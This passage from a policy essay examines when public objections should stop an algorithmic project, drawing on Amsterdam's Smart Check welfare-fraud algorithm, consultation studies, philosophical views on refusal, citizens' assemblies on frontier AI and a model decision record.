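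Officials who stop a project should state what they are ruling out. If they reject a fraud score because the data are poor, they could reasonably reconsider it when the data improve. But better data would not be a good reason to bring back a score they rejected because applicants refuse to be scored at all. Chappidi and Singh similarly recommend that organisations write down what would lead them to revisit an abandoned project.

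### Whether officials act on public comments

Governments also ask for comments on AI policy, and how they respond gives some idea of how they might treat objections to a system. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examined consultations in three countries. Australia received 510 submissions on responsible AI, the United States 326 on openly available AI models, and Colombia 73 on a national plan for ethical AI.

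Colombia gave people just over a week to comment and published the final plan six days after the deadline. The ministry said its staff had analysed the comments and included relevant ones, but the plan kept the structure and content of the draft. In the United States, an official said the agency had "listened to concerns", but the agency's report didn't explain how the comments had influenced it.

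Australia did more in its interim response, which it published about five months after comments closed. The response summarised people's concerns and connected them to specific measures, including a temporary expert group to advise on safeguards, which ran until September 2024.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive, meaning that none changed its policies in response to the comments. That seems a little harsh on Australia, which linked at least one measure to what people had asked for. But the general criticism is fair, since people who commented in Colombia or the United States had little way to find out whether their comments had made a difference. Across OECD countries, only 32% of people think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation.

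These were open calls for comments on broad policies, and most people never heard about them. In Colombia, more than half of the respondents were academics. A council that meets officials several times about one algorithm probably has more influence, as the changes to Smart Check suggest. Even so, Amsterdam's officials accepted advice on the system's design but rejected advice not to build it.

### The missing successes

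None of the cases documented here is a clear example of an organisation consulting affected people early and abandoning an AI project because they said no. The closest is Atlantic Plaza Towers, a Brooklyn apartment complex where the landlord planned to install facial recognition. Tenants worked with a legal group to oppose the plan and protested outside the complex, and the landlord dropped it in 2019. But the tenants organised this resistance themselves, and the landlord had not offered them a choice.

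It is just as hard to find a case where early consultation changed a contested system and won over its opponents. The participants in Pittsburgh's food-rescue project trusted their algorithm, but they had volunteered to help build it. Consultation changed both Smart Check and Missouri's algorithm but did not satisfy the critics.

Such cases may well exist. If residents reject an idea at a first meeting and officials drop it, there may be no contract, software or news story. Officials may also avoid proposing a system because they expect opposition, so no meeting takes place.

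The 85% figure is therefore a poor guide to when organisations usually abandon systems. Suppose the database includes half of all systems abandoned after deployment but only one in 50 of those abandoned earlier. Its 77 later cases would then represent 154 systems, and its 14 earlier cases would represent 700, so most systems would have been abandoned before deployment. Nobody knows the real recording rates, so we can't tell from the data whether early objections rarely succeed or succeed without anyone writing about them.

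The reasons organisations give for stopping a project can be incomplete. When Stanford took its language model Alpaca offline after criticism that it produced misinformation, a spokesperson publicly mentioned the cost of maintaining it. Johnson and colleagues found that few organisations explained publicly why they had abandoned an algorithm. They suspect that pressure from shareholders or financial forecasts sometimes played a part.

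Public bodies could fill some of these gaps by publishing their decisions not to build. A short entry in a public register could describe the proposal, who objected and why, what else influenced the decision, and what would have to change before officials considered it again. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check remains online with the status "out of use", but it still lists the advantages officials expected before the pilot and doesn't mention the Participation Council's advice to stop.

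## Deciding whether disagreement is a reason to stop

In the earlier example, 18 of 200 benefit applicants still refused the city's screening tool after better evidence, a redesign and offers of compensation. The tests can show that these refusals are settled, but not whether the city should stop because of them. The answer depends on what gives someone a claim to stop a public project.

### Four views of a refusal

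Some people put consent first, holding that anyone who would bear a serious risk may refuse it. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that an action is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. He compares people's objections one at a time, so in his view small savings for 100,000 taxpayers don't justify making one applicant miss her rent. Indigenous peoples have a more formal claim to consent. Under the UN's 2007 declaration on their rights, states should seek their free, prior and informed consent before approving projects that affect their land. Income-support applicants could hardly give free consent, because they can't afford to turn the money down.

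If everyone who bears a risk could refuse it, a city could never build a road. Scanlon avoids this problem by asking what a person could reasonably reject, given what others would suffer if she refused. But someone then has to judge which refusals are reasonable, and when the risk is losing welfare benefits, people who don't claim them may judge badly. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys in which more than 3,200 people in the US and UK chose between a slow decision on benefits by a human and a faster one by AI, with a 5% to 30% higher risk of wrongful rejection. Benefit recipients rejected AI more often than other people. Non-recipients overestimated how much recipients would trust AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

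Defenders of democratic authority start from the fact that people never stop disagreeing. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Jeremy Waldron argues that people disagree in good faith about justice and rights but still need to act together, and that a majority vote respects them by counting each person's view equally. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano adds that people are fallible and tend to favour their own interests, so an equal say lets everyone see that society treats them as equals. On this view, 18 lasting refusals are normal politics, and the city should hold a vote.

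But applicants make up 4% of the city's residents and could lose every vote about benefits. Christiano accepts that democratic decisions have less authority over a minority that always loses. Waldron would reply that a minority veto is also a procedure, that it gives some people more say than others, and that people will disagree about who deserves it. The argument also applies only to decisions that voters or their representatives have made. Amsterdam's elected council learned about Smart Check a year after the Participation Council had asked officials to stop, so officials couldn't claim democratic authority in 2022.

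Other critics think some projects shouldn't be open to negotiation. According to the Pulitzer Center, Hans de Zwart, who advised Amsterdam, said officials had followed every recommendation for responsible AI and still "continued with something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He doubts that a government should be allowed to use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. Amnesty International and some welfare recipients argue that public bodies shouldn't use AI for decisions like these. For people who hold this view, even attending a consultation is risky, because officials can cite the meetings as evidence of support.

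But an applicant who has had three unannounced home visits might prefer a score, and nobody appointed de Zwart to refuse it for her. He could reply that societies already ban some things regardless of consent, as the EU's AI Act does with certain kinds of social scoring. This reply works for projects that would violate a similar right, so anyone who calls a project non-negotiable should say which right it would violate.

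The remaining view is that stopping also harms people, and that the city should compare the tool with what would happen without it. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, since nobody in Amsterdam had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias.

*When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) shows how an organisation can reject a tool that would help people. In its invented example, clinicians check scans from 1,000 patients for cancer, and 200 of the patients have it.

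| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 145 | 160 |
| Cancers missed | 55 | 40 |
| False alarms | 180 | 160 |

With the AI, clinicians find 25 cancers they would have missed and miss 10 they would have found. Lehner and Yeo assume that reviewers trace 80% of those 10 misses to the AI but notice only 1% of the 25 successes. The clinic therefore hears about eight harms and almost no benefits. Under their assumptions about lawsuits and publicity, the AI more than doubles the value of the diagnoses but leaves the managers who chose it worse off.

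Amsterdam's alderman gave a similar reason for stopping Smart Check. He told the elected council that a pilot with enormous bias would have been "very difficult to justify", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. A public body is also responsible for its caseworkers' errors, so it has less reason to give the errors a new tool causes more weight than the errors it prevents.

A more serious problem is who makes the comparison. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, and replies that nobody elected him to make that choice. A project's supporters may also compare it only with the present system, and not with other options. In Amsterdam, a councillor and her colleague discussed spending the money on more staff to contact people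 in person, while de Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but haven't applied. People who favor making the comparison can accept both points, as long as someone also counts the harm from doing nothing.

### The questions that decide between them

Each view has to concede something to its critics. These concessions produce five questions that the city can answer about a particular project.

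| Question | Why it matters | Answer that strengthens a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the burden? | Majority rule is least convincing when one group always loses | One group bears it while others get the savings |
| How grave is it, and can anyone reverse it? | People can't have a veto over every small cost | It could mean debt, eviction or a lasting record of suspicion |
| Can people opt out? | Someone who can leave has less need to stop the project for everyone | No, or only by giving up the benefit |
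| Is the present arrangement acceptable? | Stopping has victims too | Yes, or the city could improve it without the tool |
| Does the claim concern a right or a preference? | A vote can settle preferences, but it shouldn't remove someone's rights | A right, such as equal treatment |

The last question is often the hardest, because people also disagree about rights. A useful test is to ask the objector whether the city could fairly do the same thing to somebody else. An applicant who would accept the city scoring only business owners is defending her own interests. An applicant who thinks the city may not treat anyone's age as a sign of dishonesty is claiming a right. That claim could be correct even if nobody else made it, so the city should send it to a lawyer or an equality body rather than rely on how many people agree.

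### Why disagreement alone is a weak reason

Suppose the city promised to stop if even one participant still refused the tool after every attempt to resolve the disagreement. If one resident in 100 would still refuse, a random panel of 30 has a 74% chance of including none of them. For a forum of 500, the chance is less than 1%. The outcome would depend mainly on how many people the city asked, so officials could usually get approval by holding a small panel, and opponents could block almost any tool by demanding a large forum.

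A higher threshold, such as 10% of participants, would reduce this problem. But the same rule would rule out the present system if 10% of applicants refused on principle to let caseworkers inspect their bank statements. The city has to either use the tool or manage without it, so it can't reject both. Disagreement gives it no reason to favour the existing arrangement, although the burdens of each option might. A rule based on disagreement also rewards people for refusing to compromise.

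Now suppose that 180 of the 200 applicants refuse the tool, not 18. This is a much better reason to stop, because almost all of the people who would bear most of the tool's errors have rejected it. The computer scientist Elissa Redmiles gave the Pulitzer Center's reporters a practical reason as well: "Such systems only work when people buy into them." Yet a search for irreconcilable values among the applicants would find very little, because they mostly agree. A citywide poll might not reveal a problem either, since overall support would be about 96% if all other residents supported the tool.

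Even near-unanimous opposition isn't enough reason to stop by itself. Restaurant owners might all oppose hygiene inspections, but the city should inspect their kitchens anyway, because diners could become seriously ill and can't check for themselves. Similarly, applicants can't reasonably refuse every check on their claims, but they have a stronger case against a particular check if the city could use a less burdensome one that works about as well.

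The 18 principled objectors might still be right. If the tool would violate their right to equal treatment, the city should stop for that reason, whatever the other 182 applicants think.

### Options between going ahead and stopping

The city doesn't have to choose between the full tool and nothing. Several other options might meet an objection, but each can fail.

| Option | When it could help | How it could fail |
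|---|---|---|
| Narrower use, such as pointing out missing documents | People object to suspicion but not to software | Officials add a fraud score later |
| Opt-out | People object to being scored themselves | Staff treat opting out as suspicious, or those who opt out wait longer |
| Local variation | Values or needs differ between places | People with the same claim get different treatment |
| Pilot with stopping conditions | The dispute is about how well the tool works | Real applicants suffer from its errors, and the result is unclear |
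| Delay | Someone can supply a missing fact by a known date | The present system keeps harming people, or officials sign contracts in the meantime |

An appeal is a poor substitute for an opt-out, because an applicant can appeal only after the tool has harmed her. In the surveys that the Max Planck Society describes, telling people they could appeal to a human increased their trust in AI only slightly. Many British participants preferred a human caseworker even if the AI was just as fast and accurate.

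DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, argues that AI's effects differ between regions and that people in different countries may want different things from AI in health care. This is a good reason to let two countries make different choices. It is a weaker reason to let two districts of one city do so, because an applicant could fairly ask why her address determines whether an algorithm scores her.

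A pilot needs stopping conditions before it starts, including a rule for inconclusive results. Amsterdam's pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. Suppose half came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 12.5% of women and 10% of men. A standard significance test would detect that gap only about a third of the time, and the city would need about 5,000 applications for an 80% chance of detecting it. With a small pilot, "stop if we find bias" would usually let this biased model continue, while "stop unless we can rule out a gap this large" would often reject a fair one. Applicants bear the errors, so they should have a say in which rule the city uses.

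A search for compromise can also remove the option to stop. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, often cites an online assembly on scam advertising. Tang (2026) reports that 85% of participants supported the final package and the other 15% said they could live with it. But Tang also explains that each table of ten could pass on only ideas that everyone there could live with, so the tables did not pass on the most drastic proposals.

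This worked for choosing among measures against scams, but such a rule would remove a proposal like "don't build the tool." According to Tang, Taiwan now asks people harmed by each category of AI system to help set the terms on which such systems may enter the country. That gives affected people more influence, but the city should still put the no-build option to a separate vote.

### Amsterdam in March 2022

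The Participation Council advised Amsterdam to stop developing Smart Check, and most of the five answers supported that advice. Applicants would suffer the wrongful investigations, while the city would get much of the expected savings. An investigation could delay a payment or push someone into debt, and the city couldn't undo an unannounced home visit. Anyone who needed income support had no practical way to avoid the algorithm.

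The council also wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". Amsterdam's data protection officer and Personal Data Commission had approved the project, so this legal claim was open to dispute. But their approval didn't address the council's complaint about democratic control.

The present arrangement makes the decision difficult, because council members thought it discriminated too. If Smart Check had worked as officials hoped, fewer applicants would have faced investigations. The council evidently doubted it would work that well, since openresearch.amsterdam records the council's view that the algorithm would harm citizens' rights without adding significant value.

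In March 2022, officials did not yet know that the first model and the caseworkers were biased in opposite directions, because they didn't test the model until May. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* concludes that the model was more biased against vulnerable groups overall than the caseworkers were. Stopping would not have protected everyone, because the caseworkers were biased too. But their bias was a reason to correct their decisions, which the city could have done without an algorithm, rather than a reason to prefer the model.

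Officials should probably have ruled out scoring live applications until they had answered the council's objections and the elected council had voted. The case for cancelling the May test was weaker, because the test had no consequences for the applicants involved and produced useful evidence about both the caseworkers and the model. But it processed personal data, which was one of the council's objections, so officials should have asked the council about that test separately.

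Officials could have asked a few hundred welfare recipients whether they agreed with the council, and should also have asked them which problem to solve. Council member Anke van der Vliet and other advocates were more worried about the rising cost of living, the paperwork required for every change in circumstances, and the city's distrust of recipients. A better fraud score would have done little about the cost of living or the paperwork, and might have made the distrust worse.

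### Whether people accept decisions they lose

If a city goes ahead despite disagreement, some people won't get their way. Political scientists call their willingness to accept the outcome as legitimate "losers' consent". In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether hearing other people's experiences makes this consent more likely.

In one study, 181 Americans voted on three proposals, such as a $30 minimum wage, and were all told that each decision had gone against them. Beforehand, about half had a 45-minute voice interview with an AI system about their lives and opinions. About half of all participants saw a map of the people interviewed, arranged by a language model's prediction of how much each would support the proposal. This group then explored at least three profiles, with transcripts and recordings of those people describing their experiences.

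Among people who hadn't been interviewed, the map increased trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. Willingness to comply rose by 0.34, but that estimate was much less certain. The map had no clear effect on support for the policies, so people seem to have become more accepting of the decisions without changing their minds about the policies.

The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations. But among interviewees, the map increased trust by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees felt more invested and so reacted more negatively to losing. One participant who was interviewed but saw no map said that "they must have listened" when a vote went the right way, but not when it failed. A city that consults applicants at length and then overrules them could face the same reaction.

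The study also shows that people can trust a process that doesn't deserve it. To make everyone lose, the researchers selected the profiles on each map so that average support matched the result they had chosen. Some participants suspected that the percentages weren't real, but one of them decided that the profiles were genuine after hearing their own recording. The recordings were genuine, but the researchers' selection had falsified the balance of opinion.

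These decisions were simulated and didn't affect the participants' wages or jobs. An applicant whose payment is late has much more to accept. Letting residents hear each other's experiences is still a good idea, but high trust afterwards shouldn't count as evidence that the city made the right decision.

### Letting a citizens' assembly set the pace of AI

Disagreement about whether to stop also arises over frontier AI, the most capable systems. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which 55% to 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. These results are a good reason to consult the public more carefully, but they don't settle the matter, because the questions differed and these were ordinary polls.

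On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Tang argue that their agreement isn't enough, because companies and governments all fear that their rivals will keep racing. They compare the situation to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. All the hunters would prefer the stag, but one who doubts the others will settle for a hare.

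Suppose a company values a shared slowdown at 4, racing at 3 whatever its rivals do, and slowing down while any rival races at 0. It gains from slowing down only if it believes the chance that every rival will also slow down is more than 75%. With five rivals deciding independently, each would have to be about 94% likely to slow down.

Landemore and Tang think companies and governments need verification of what each company is doing, and a witness that all sides find credible, to reach that level of confidence. Outside evaluators can supply some of the verification, but they won't reassure a rival government if the companies engage them and set the risk thresholds they apply. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

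Landemore has been developing this idea for some time. With the philosopher John Tasioulas, she suggested adding an international citizens' assembly to OpenAI's appointed board, or replacing the appointed members with one, as Democracy Without Borders describes. In August 2026, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, set out a global consultation in three stages:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do for them, "if anything", and what it should never do. This could produce a draft within months.
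2. People discuss and revise the draft with each other online.
3. Local and national assemblies, ideally with referendums, send their results to a global assembly, which can confirm, change or replace the draft.

No court could enforce the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which many governments violate but critics can still cite.

The stag hunt may be the wrong comparison, because it assumes that everyone prefers a shared slowdown to winning. Hendrix quotes President Trump saying "whoever wins AI, wins". A government that believes this might keep racing even if it trusted its rivals completely, so a credible witness wouldn't change its decision.

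*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a blog post from August 2026, argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk a society should accept and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately, but poorly suited to diagnosing technical failures or responding to emergencies, which require speed, expertise and sometimes secret information. Setting the pace of AI involves both kinds of work, so an assembly could decide in advance which risks would require a slowdown, experts could judge whether a model poses them, and the assembly could later review how companies and governments responded.

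Holding an assembly too early could also do harm. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post about an earlier proposal, describes a hypothetical global climate assembly in the early 1970s. Such an assembly might have concluded that air pollution was urgent and climate change a distant problem, and people could have cited that conclusion long afterwards. Landemore's plan reduces this risk by letting later stages replace earlier ones, but only if the later stages take place.

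Landemore accepts that the first stage would have limited legitimacy. It would exclude people who don't use the chatbots, and the companies' models might distort the answers. She cites an Economist analysis that found AI models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in 88 countries. She replies that many early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them. But those constitutions created institutions with real power. The companies could cite a global consultation as public approval while ignoring any part that would slow them down.

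The five questions strengthen the case for letting the public make a real decision. Almost nobody can opt out of the effects of frontier AI, and the worst possible outcomes would be irreversible. But a slowdown could delay medical treatments, and its effects would differ between rich and poor countries. A well-briefed assembly could weigh these trade-offs better than poll respondents could. Before it meets, companies and governments should state publicly what they will do if it asks them to stop.

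### A model decision record

Whatever the city decides, it should publish its reasons in a form that later officials can't easily misread. The record below is for the invented case in which 180 of the 200 applicants refused the tool. If only 18 had refused, the city could reasonably have approved a pilot with an opt-out, and the record would list the conditions for ending the pilot.

| Item | Entry |
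|---|---|
| Proposal | A score that selects income-support applications for investigation, with a caseworker reviewing every flag |
| Decision | The city will not build or buy the tool (non-development) |
| Scope | Covers any system that ranks individual applicants by suspicion. Does not cover software that points out missing documents |
| Who decided | The elected council, by 24 votes to 15, after advice from two citizen panels |
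| Who took part | 200 randomly selected applicants, 1,000 other residents and 40 caseworkers |
| Result | 180 applicants refused the tool on three separate days, including after test results and two redesigns. 62% of other residents supported it |
| Reasons | Applicants would bear nearly all the wrongful investigations and could not opt out. More caseworkers and a shorter form could prevent many of the same errors |
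| What did not decide the matter | The tool's error rate. Most applicants who refused said they would also refuse a more accurate score |
| Dissent | 20 applicants wanted the tool because they expected fewer home visits. 15 councillors thought the savings justified a pilot. The full statements are attached |
| Harm from stopping | Last year, investigators found nothing wrong in 520 of 1,000 cases. Those applicants had to wait longer for their money |
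| What the city will do instead | Hire six caseworkers, shorten the form and publish an independent audit of bias in caseworkers' decisions within 12 months |
| Grounds for reopening | A majority of a new random sample of applicants asks for it, or the audit finds serious harm that the city can't reduce in another way |
| Not grounds for reopening | A cheaper product, a new supplier or a more accurate score |
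| Procedure for reopening | Applicants must be able to choose "no tool" again, and the elected council must vote before any work starts |
| Who checks | The city ombudsman reports every year on whether officials have kept to this decision |
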